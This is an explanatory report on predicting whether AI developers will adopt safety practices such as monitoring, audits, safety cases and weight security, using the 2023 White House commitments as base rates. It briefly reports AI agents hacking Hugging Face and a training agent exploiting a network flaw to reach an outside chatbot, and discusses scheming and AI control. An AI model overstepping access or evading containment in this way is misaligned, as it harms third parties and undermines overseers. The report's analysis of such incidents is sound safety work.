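# Predicting whether AI developers will adopt proposed safety practices

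## AI developers, safety practices and the research on adoption

Predicting the adoption of AI safety practices means estimating the chance that a given company will put a given measure into use by a given date. A safety practice is a repeatable measure meant to reduce harm from AI systems, so a single donation or a signature on an open letter does not count. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most lists also include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

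There is no sharp line between frontier developers and other AI companies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks, including Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic and Naver. Any estimate of how common a practice is among frontier developers depends on whether it includes those companies.

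### The main kinds of safety practice

In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, preferably before public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let the US government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

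Monitoring means watching what a model does while it runs and stepping in when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces one at a time. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute, and which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

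A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's oversight, so developers limit who can access them. All twelve policies in METR's comparison except Naver's include measures to secure the weights.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks define capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Anthropic's, for instance, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in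 *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve.

An audit, unlike a test of a model, examines whether the company has the controls it describes and whether they work. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor. The accord set no dates, but in December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

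Developers can also hold a model back or stop work on it until safeguards are adequate. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Written commitments to stop are fairly common. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

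### Why adoption is uncertain

The company pays for a safety practice, and other people get much of the benefit. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Other practices make the product less useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that limiting what a model can do may hinder commercial aims, since the programming skill that customers pay for can also help an attacker.

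The harm that these measures prevent would fall largely on outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down. Economists call such harm an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it unless someone makes them spend more. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blamed "race dynamics" for developers' unsafe decisions, "whose costs are borne by the American people". The Associated Press reported his remark in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

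Companies do adopt some safety practices, and part of the harm from unsafe AI does come back to the developer. OpenAI, for example, faces a class-action lawsuit over its AI agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement with contributions from more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff, describes doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to the use of AI agents. A practice that settles those doubts may therefore pay for itself by attracting customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar incentive through insurance. Once it is clear who carries the risk of AI-related losses, businesses have a financial reason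 to prefer audited models, and developers have a reason to get audited. The paper acknowledges that the strength of this incentive is uncertain. A developer's own incentive to adopt a practice therefore varies a good deal by practice and by company.

The law requires AI developers to adopt safety practices in only a few places. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of models that pose "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under those two laws. Most other measures in the United States rest on voluntary public commitments that no law enforces. A White House official confirmed to Axios that the framework under which developers bring their strongest models to the federal government is voluntary (*White House finalizes AI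 framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The September accord is also voluntary. President Trump described it as "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

A promise of this kind is weak evidence about adoption, because the company can drop it without legal penalty and may have promised only what it was already doing. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the signatories had already taken some of the accord's steps in some form or had pledged to take them.

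AI companies do not use all the safety methods that exist. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them.

### Two bodies of research

Research on organizational buying studies how companies decide what to buy, and especially who takes part. Its main lesson is that a company seldom acts as a single decision-maker. Sheth (1973), in *A Model of Industrial Buyer Behavior*, drew together earlier studies of manufacturers and found that at least three departments usually had a hand in a purchase. Purchasing agents wanted a low price, engineers wanted quality and prior testing, and the people who would use the product wanted prompt delivery and easy servicing. Later writers call everyone who takes part in such a decision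 the buying center. Sheth also proposed that a joint decision is more likely when the company is large, the purchase is its first of that kind, or the perceived risk is high, and that one party is more likely to decide alone when time is short. If that holds for AI developers, an emergency changes who decides as well as how fast. It may not carry over, because Sheth called the evidence from industrial buying "sketchy" on exactly these points, and a factory choosing a parts supplier is in a quite different position from an AI company deciding whether to let outsiders test an unreleased model.

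Research on the adoption of innovations studies which features go with the uptake of something new. Its standard text is *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers. Rogers held that people adopt an innovation sooner when they see a clear advantage over what they do now, when it fits their existing habits and values, when it is simple, when they can try it on a small scale first, and when they can see the results. Later work on companies added features of the organization, such as its size and spare resources, and of its surroundings, such as competitors and regulators. Much of this applies easily to AI safety practices. A developer can try a new monitoring tool on one model before extending it to all of them, but a training pause is hard to try on a small scale. The classic studies, however, followed people who stood to gain directly, such as Iowa farmers choosing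 a higher-yielding seed corn, while much of the gain from a safety practice goes to someone else. The benefit is also hard to see, because a practice that works prevents harm. Both facts suggest slower uptake than one would expect from the older studies.

### Five factors

People who try to predict whether a company will act tend to ask whether an executive backs the action, whether a deadline forces it, what happens if the company delays, and how the company has acted in the past. The pledge to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 illustrates these questions.

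An executive sponsor is a senior leader who backs a practice and can give it staff, money or computing power. The accord's signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, which suggests strong backing, though a signature does not itself provide a budget. A forcing deadline is a date after which a company is worse off if it hasn't decided. The pledge has a date, but whether it forces a decision depends on what happens to a company that misses it, and the accord has no announced penalty. Delay can also have consequences that don't depend on a deadline. A company without an auditor may be in a worse position after the next serious incident, or it may lose nothing. Several of the six companies, though not xAI, had made earlier promises to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the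 White House?* (2025) examines whether companies kept them.

All four factors concern the company and its situation, so the list needs a fifth for the practice itself, covering its cost and how well it fits the way people already work. A company can adopt a cheap practice that fits well with hardly any internal support, and can fail to adopt an expensive one despite an enthusiastic chief executive. Signing a contract with an auditor is cheap for companies of this size. Letting the auditor's findings delay a release would be far more expensive, and the pledge does not require it. As Stan points out, the pledge also sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A forecaster could reasonably be confident that most of the six companies will hire an auditor, but much less confident that an audit will change what any of them does.

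No validated model predicts adoption by AI developers. Validation would require building a model on one set of decisions and testing it on another, and there are too few decisions for that. The oldest frontier safety framework dates from 2023, and there are only about a dozen companies. Their choices are also not independent. When six companies accept the same deadline after the same meeting with the same officials, their decisions provide evidence closer to that of one event than six. The method therefore has to borrow its factors from research on other industries and test them on a small number of companies. It can give a probability and show the reasoning behind it, but it cannot supply fixed weights for the five factors, and the evidence is too limited to separate a forecast of 62% from one of 65%.

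Even rough probabilities of adoption are useful to people who have to choose between safety practices before they know which ones developers will adopt. A researcher may have time to develop only one of two techniques, and a slightly weaker technique that developers will use can prevent more harm than a stronger one that they won't. Funders face the same choice on a larger scale. In child safety, for example, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature and list standardization and adoption among the main obstacles to progress, which is a reason to fund shared standards ahead of another detection method.

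Regulators need to know which practices will spread without a law and which only the most cautious companies will adopt. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats such limited adoption as the problem to solve, because audits achieve their full purpose only if every frontier developer submits to them. The September accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Staff inside the companies have the most immediate use for a forecast. For example, an engineer who wants better monitoring may learn from one that the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, and that they need to persuade whoever allocates it.

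## Stating exactly what would count as adoption

A forecast is useful only if its readers can later agree on whether it came true. The question "Will OpenAI adopt safety cases?" is too vague for that. In December 2026, a supporter of the company could answer yes because OpenAI has described safety cases as part of how it develops models, while a critic could answer no because describing a process doesn't show that anyone has carried it out. They would agree on the facts but disagree about what "adopt" means, so a forecaster has to define the word before estimating a probability.

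### Four stages of adoption

Adoption has four stages: announced, in force, followed in a real case, and sustained. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

A company has announced a practice once it has publicly promised to use it. A dated statement is enough to show this, so this stage is easy to check, but an announcement is weak evidence of what staff do.

A practice is in force when a rule binds staff now. The evidence is a current policy that uses wording such as "we require" and names who applies it. For example, OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An outsider can confirm that this rule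 exists, but would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken it, because the company itself judges what is sufficient.

To show that a company followed a practice in a real case, the evidence should identify a model, a date and a decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, is a fairly good example. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. It had never put a model at that level before. Such evidence is most convincing when the rule led to something the company would rather have avoided. If the company did only what it would have done anyway, the case is weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

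Real cases can also be ambiguous. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a highest-priority alert or pause the activity. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped after two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI monitors its training runs. Whether staff followed the 30-minute rule depends on whether the system gave the alert the highest priority.

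A practice counts as sustained if the company still follows it after some time and under some pressure. The forecaster has to choose the period, such as twelve months or the next two major releases. A practice that began in the autumn of 2026 cannot have lasted that long by December.

Companies don't always go through the stages in order, and one document can cover several. In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI wrote that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements and planned to revise the Preparedness Framework. Recording the whole post as "adopted" would overstate how far the security work had got and count a revision that OpenAI had not yet written.

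### The parts of good resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are written rules for which facts would make a forecast true or false. They should specify the company, the practice, what the practice must include at minimum, the date, the source of evidence, and how to resolve the forecast if the company discloses nothing.

A question about adoption should name the company. The answer to "Will any frontier developer do this?" is much more likely to be yes than the answer to the same question about xAI alone, and it can depend on whether smaller developers such as Magic or Naver count as frontier developers. Mergers also create ambiguity, so a question about xAI should specify whether a policy of its parent company, SpaceX, would be enough.

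It is safer to define a practice by what people do than by what the company calls it. For instance, the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for an "affirmative case" for certain advanced models. In it, the company would identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. That is close to a safety case, but a search for the words "safety case" would miss it.

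Minimum content is the least a company can do and still count as having adopted the practice. Without a stated minimum, giving one consultant access to a model for an afternoon would count as outside testing. A usable minimum might be two weeks of access before release for an organization that holds no shares in the developer.

Most questions need two dates, one by which the company must be using the practice and a later one by which the evidence must be public, because reports tend to come out some time after the events. For example, OpenAI published its report on the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in on August 26.

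The criteria should also settle whose account counts, because accounts can conflict. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson described research leaders for separate risk areas, all reporting to the head of safety. This is similar to the newspaper's account, in which senior staff within existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Yet the two accounts would give opposite answers to a question about whether OpenAI would "disband" the team. It would be better to ask about something both sides describe the same way, such as who leads the work on each risk, and to name a person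 who decides if the accounts still differ.

### When the company discloses nothing

A company may have adopted a practice without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and much safety work concerns models that the public never sees. OpenAI's governance framework for the California and EU laws covers the models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. OpenAI could easily have a safeguard on a training run that the framework doesn't mention.

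An example with invented numbers shows how much silence should change an estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a company will have a practice in use by a certain date. If it does, there is a 50% chance that evidence becomes public. If it doesn't, there is a 25% chance that a journalist or whistleblower reveals that. There is then a 40% chance that the company has the practice but no evidence becomes public (0.8 × 0.5), and a 15% chance that it lacks the practice but nobody reveals that (0.2 × 0.75). If the public hears nothing, the chance that the company has the practice is 40/55, or about 73%, so silence lowers the estimate by only about 7 percentage points.

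Silence is stronger evidence against adoption when a company usually publishes such information. If the chance of disclosure were 95% instead of 50%, silence would lower the estimate from 80% to about 21%.

The criteria can handle this in two ways. The first is to count silence as a no, which gives the example question a 40% chance of a yes. This rule gives every such question an answer, and it suits a regulator or funder who can't rely on what nobody can check. But the forecast then covers both adoption and disclosure, so a secretive company may score low only because it discloses little. The forecast's wording should make clear that it covers both.

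The other way is to close the question without an answer, as forecasting sites such as Metaculus sometimes do. About 89% of the questions that do get an answer (40 of 45) would then be a yes. This avoids treating a secret practice as an absent one, but the remaining cases are a biased sample, since companies publicize what they do more readily than what they fail to do. Anyone scoring the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 has to make the same choice.

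Counting silence as a no is usually the better rule for a public forecast, if the forecaster also records a separate estimate of whether the practice exists. In the example, the forecaster would record both 40% and 80%. A researcher deciding which technique to develop would care more about the 80%.

### Greenblatt's forecast about safety cases

Safety cases show how much the wording matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to the decision to deploy a system, which has to be "acceptably safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers the decision to develop a system, including training it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Neither phrase specifies how much risk is acceptable.

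In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used a much stricter standard, the high-assurance safety case. This is a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. Greenblatt suggested that the total risk over the company's lifetime might have to be below 0.25%. Greenblatt estimated a less than 20% chance that companies would succeed in making such cases if, within four years, they built and used AI that outperforms top human experts.

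Part of the argument was that a company can't promise so low a risk if someone can steal its model weights. Greenblatt thought a company would very likely need the highest security level in a RAND report on protecting weights, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. No company seemed likely to reach that level within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

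The rest of the technical argument was about scheming, in which an AI secretly works toward goals its developers did not intend. Greenblatt expected that it would be hard to rule this out with tests. Even if all the evidence turned out well, which Greenblatt thought perhaps 15% likely, the estimated chance of scheming might fall only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would then require cutting the risk by another factor of about 12. AI control, meaning safeguards that prevent serious harm even if the AI is scheming, could provide some of that reduction. Greenblatt saw perhaps a 40% chance that control could not reduce the risk even tenfold without burdening the company more than it could bear.

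Earlier AI systems might be able to do much of the safety research. Greenblatt estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that they might add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves, at least to show that they would not sabotage the research.

Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop and wait until it could make the case. The pause might have to last many years, and a company that paused alone would drop out of the competition. Greenblatt thought that a developer more responsible than its rivals would often be right to continue, since it could use its own AI to reduce the risk from theirs. OpenAI did pause some of its training for safety reasons in 2026, but only for weeks, so this is weak evidence about whether a company would pause for years.

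### OpenAI's guidelines and three versions of the question

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The procedure itself is more definite. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. 卜 also reported that OpenAI was still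 putting these recommendations into effect.

By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

A forecaster could turn these developments into at least three questions, all with a deadline of June 30, 2027:

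- Will OpenAI have published a document in which it describes safety cases as part of its process for frontier models?
- Will OpenAI have completed a written safety case for an identified frontier reinforcement learning run before starting or continuing that run? The case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and must come with a dissent report. A public statement from OpenAI, its auditor or a regulator is enough evidence. Silence counts as a no.
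- Will an organization independent of OpenAI have read the full safety case for such a run and published a finding that the evidence supports its conclusion? Silence counts as a no.

If using the name counts as adoption, the November document shows that the company has already adopted the practice. The September guidelines alone would have left this open to dispute, because a company that calls something an aspiration has not clearly made it part of its process.

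If adoption requires a document for a real run, the answer is uncertain. A safety review before each move is evidence of a process, but it doesn't show that a written case exists for any particular run. OpenAI has set out the steps in some detail and assigned senior people to them, so a 75% chance that it completes at least one qualifying case by the deadline seems reasonable. Public confirmation is less likely, because the disclosure rule that 卜 describes applies to investigations of serious incidents, and a safety case would contain security details that the company has reason to withhold. If the chance that OpenAI or someone else publicly confirms a completed case is 40%, the probability of a yes is about 30%.

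A yes becomes unlikely if an outsider has to find that the argument holds. An independent organization would need to see the whole case, agree with the company, and publish that conclusion by the deadline. Even if there were a 40% chance of a published outside conclusion once the document was publicly confirmed, and half of such conclusions were favorable, the probability of a yes would be 6% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). These inputs are rough judgments, and someone with better information about OpenAI's auditors might double the result, but it would still be far below the 30% for the document.

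This strictest version also needs a definition of independence. California law may eventually provide part of one, since OpenAI supports bills there on independent safety assessments (SB 813) and standards for AI auditors (AB 1405). For now, the forecaster has to write the definition or list acceptable organizations. METR and Redwood Research are plausible candidates because both published their own reports on the July break-in.

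Even a favorable finding from one of them would not settle Greenblatt's forecast, because it would concern one training run, while Greenblatt's standard sets a numerical limit on all the risk a company creates over its lifetime. The condition about AI that outperforms top experts would also have to be met. OpenAI's new process is therefore not evidence that Greenblatt was wrong, although it makes the weaker kinds of safety case look more achievable than they did in early 2025.

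### Common errors

Vague verbs are the most common problem, and they often come from the companies' own documents. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "defining the security measures" for advanced AI and "exploring novel controls". A company can explore something indefinitely, so no fact would make that statement false. The same passage mentions a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, and anyone can check whether the program exists.

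Words that express degree or permission cause similar problems. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework listed safeguards that "may" be applied, and Anthropic promised security that would make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely" without giving a number. A forecaster can treat only statements with "will", "shall" or "commit to" as commitments, then ask what an observer would see if the company kept them.

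Another error is to count a press release as adoption. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and outsiders cannot confirm how much the team received without the company's internal records. A forecaster who counted the promise as adoption when it was announced would have had no reason to check later whether OpenAI had kept it.

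People also change their definition of adoption after the fact, often without noticing. Someone who predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would not adopt safety cases may now feel that only the high-assurance kind ever counted, while someone who predicted the opposite may feel that the September guidelines were obviously enough. To avoid this, forecasters should write the criteria down before making the forecast and let a person with no stake in the result apply them. If the wording turns out to be bad, they should score the old question as written and open a new one.

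The company can change the definition too. OpenAI expects its guidelines to evolve, so a question that refers to them should specify the September 28, 2026 version, and the forecaster should keep a copy.

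## Estimating from each developer's past record

A forecaster can start with a base rate, which is how often similar companies have adopted similar practices in the past, and then adjust it for evidence about the particular case, such as the practice's cost or deadline. Starting from the case itself is riskier, because a vivid detail like a chief executive's speech can distract the forecaster from the past record. For example, research on the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 found that the companies had publicly shown they kept only about half of them.

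### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked what all 16 companies could show they had done by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it limits access to the staff who need it, and whether it has a program to detect insiders who might steal or leak the weights.

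The researchers gave a company a point only if they found evidence in its own public documents that it had done what the indicator describes. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about half. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording and settled them by discussion.

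The published abstract gives an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple scored 13%. Some versions of the paper give an average of 53% or 54%, partly because Palantir, which does not build frontier models, gets full marks for protecting weights in those versions.

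The scores vary as much by commitment as by company. In the table, red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and provenance means marking content to show that an AI made it.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 75% |
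| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 100% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 100% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The 92% for watermarking is too high because companies that make no audio or images received those points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Security of model weights was at the bottom of the table, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

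Wang and colleagues also found that early signers scored higher than later ones, and that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored higher than non-members (74% against 41%). These are nearly the same finding, since the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored only 37%, which suggests that signing early matters less than whatever the Forum members have in common, such as large budgets and staff who work on safety policy.

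### Combining a company's rate with a practice's rate

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that OpenAI can show a given measure for protecting its weights. OpenAI's overall rate is 83%, but the rate for weight security across all companies is only 17%. Averaging these two rates gives the wrong answer in most cases. For example, a company with an average overall rate of 52% should also have the average rate for weight security, 17%, but this method would give it about 35%.

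Baseball analysts solved the same problem decades ago. Baseball Think Factory's *The Batter/Pitcher Match Up* gives the example of a batter who gets a hit 31% of the time facing a pitcher who allows hits 29% of the time, in a league where the average is 26%. Because this pitcher allows more hits than average, the batter should do better than his usual 31%. The standard formula gives about 34%, while the midpoint of the two players' rates is only 30%.

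The formula works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The forecaster adds the log-odds of the two rates and subtracts the log-odds of the overall average:

log-odds of the estimate = log-odds of the company's rate + log-odds of the practice's rate − log-odds of the average

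The formula subtracts the general level of adoption because both rates already include it, so adding them counts it twice. For OpenAI and weight security, the log-odds are 1.59 for 83%, −1.59 for 17% and 0.08 for 52%. The result is 1.59 − 1.59 − 0.08 = −0.08, or a probability of about 48%. The midpoint of 83% and 17% happens to be close, at 50%, but for Apple the midpoint is 15% and the formula gives 3%.

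The formula assumes that a company's advantage is the same for every practice. If OpenAI's odds are 4.5 times the average company's on red-teaming, they should also be 4.5 times the average on weight security. The formula may also work less well for rare practices. *Bias in the log5 estimation of outcome of batter/pitcher matchups* points out that this kind of estimate may be most accurate when the overall average is near 50%. The White House average is near 50%, but an estimate for a practice that one company in twenty has adopted would need more caution.

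### Checking the estimate against the actual scores

OpenAI scored 67% for weight security, 19 percentage points above the estimate of 48%. With three indicators, the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The estimate amounts to expecting 1.4 points out of three, and OpenAI got two, which is too small a difference to count against the formula.

The point OpenAI missed is more informative. OpenAI had documented its cybersecurity practices for weights and its limits on access, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a program to detect insider threats. Not counting Palantir's automatic points, four of the 16 companies had documented cybersecurity practices for weights, three had documented limits on access, and only Anthropic had documented an insider-threat program. With these separate rates, the formula gives OpenAI a 60% chance of the first measure and 51% of the second, both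 of which it had, and a 23% chance of the insider-threat program, which it lacked. A forecaster should therefore use the rate for the exact practice in the question whenever one exists, since "weight security" covers measures with very different chances of adoption.

The same comparison is possible for all six Forum members:

| Company | Overall score | Estimate for weight security | Actual score |
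|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 48% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 38% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 34% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 27% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 27% | 0% |

The estimates miss by 19 points on average. That is poor, but better than using each company's overall score as the estimate, which misses by 30 points, or using 17% for every company, which misses by 33. The test is also somewhat too easy, because each company's overall score includes the three indicators being predicted.

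Meta is the clearest case of the assumption failing. It had a good record in general but showed no evidence of keeping its promise to protect model weights, probably because it lets anyone download the weights of its main Llama models. The promise also covered unreleased weights, so it still applied to Meta, but Meta had less reason to build defenses than a company that sells access to a model and keeps the weights secret. A forecaster could not have predicted this from a general rate without knowing something about the company's business.

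### Correcting for small samples

Anthropic earned both of the points available for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a score of 100%, but it might not adopt the next practice of this kind. The formula also can't use a score of 100%, because the odds of a certain event are infinite. Two or three observations are weak evidence, so a forecaster should move such a score part of the way toward the average, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

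A simple method is to add some imaginary indicators on which the company performed at the average rate. The White House scores themselves suggest how many to add. If every company had the same 52% chance on every indicator, luck alone would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual standard deviation was 19.5, so most of the differences between companies are real. Under a standard statistical model, these numbers imply about seven imaginary indicators:

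adjusted rate = (points earned + 7 × average) / (number of indicators + 7)

For OpenAI, this gives (25 + 3.6) / 37, or 77% instead of 83%, which lowers its estimate for weight security from 48% to 39%. The forecaster can then add OpenAI's direct record on weight security, two points out of three, by treating the 39% as seven imaginary indicators. This raises the estimate to 47%. For Meta, which scored zero, the same steps give an estimate of about 18%, which is more sensible than 0% after only three observations. A stricter calculation would first remove OpenAI's weight-security points from every other input to avoid counting them twice, but this lowers its estimate only from 47% to 45%.

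Shrinkage also requires choosing which average to use. The six Forum members differ by about as much as chance would produce, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. OpenAI's lead over Meta in the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI is more likely to adopt the next practice, and a forecaster could reasonably start all six near their shared average of 74%. xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments and was not in the Forum in 2025. The 41% average for non-members is a better starting point for xAI than the 52% average for all companies, although most of those non-members are quite unlike it.

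### Disclosure and conduct

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, though most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it scores zero. The base rates therefore fit questions where nondisclosure counts as a no. If the question is whether the practice exists at all, the forecaster should start from a somewhat higher probability, especially for security measures.

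Scores can also be too high, because a company can earn a point for doing something badly. Meta received credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week.

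Even careful readers of the same public record can disagree. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI the point for covering them because, in their reading, the company had expanded the program. The program may have changed, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have read its terms differently. Either way, a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

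### Cheap promises

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. All 16 earned a point for belonging to an AI safety forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Publishing a document also takes fairly little effort, yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so.

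A company's overall rate averages easy and hard promises, so it will be too high for a demanding practice and too low for a trivial one. The practice's own rate corrects for this, but a new practice doesn't have one, so the forecaster has to use the rate for the most similar practice. For outside audits, that might be outside red-teaming, for which eight of the 16 companies earned the point. But Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned it for taking part in a public red-teaming event, which is far less demanding than letting an auditor examine the company's controls, so the starting rate for audits should be well below 50%.

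The 52% also reflects a selection effect. It is the rate at which companies could show that they had kept a promise. They had agreed to everything on the White House list, and they were unlikely to agree to measures they strongly opposed. The starting probability should therefore be lower for a practice that has only been proposed to a company.

### Old records

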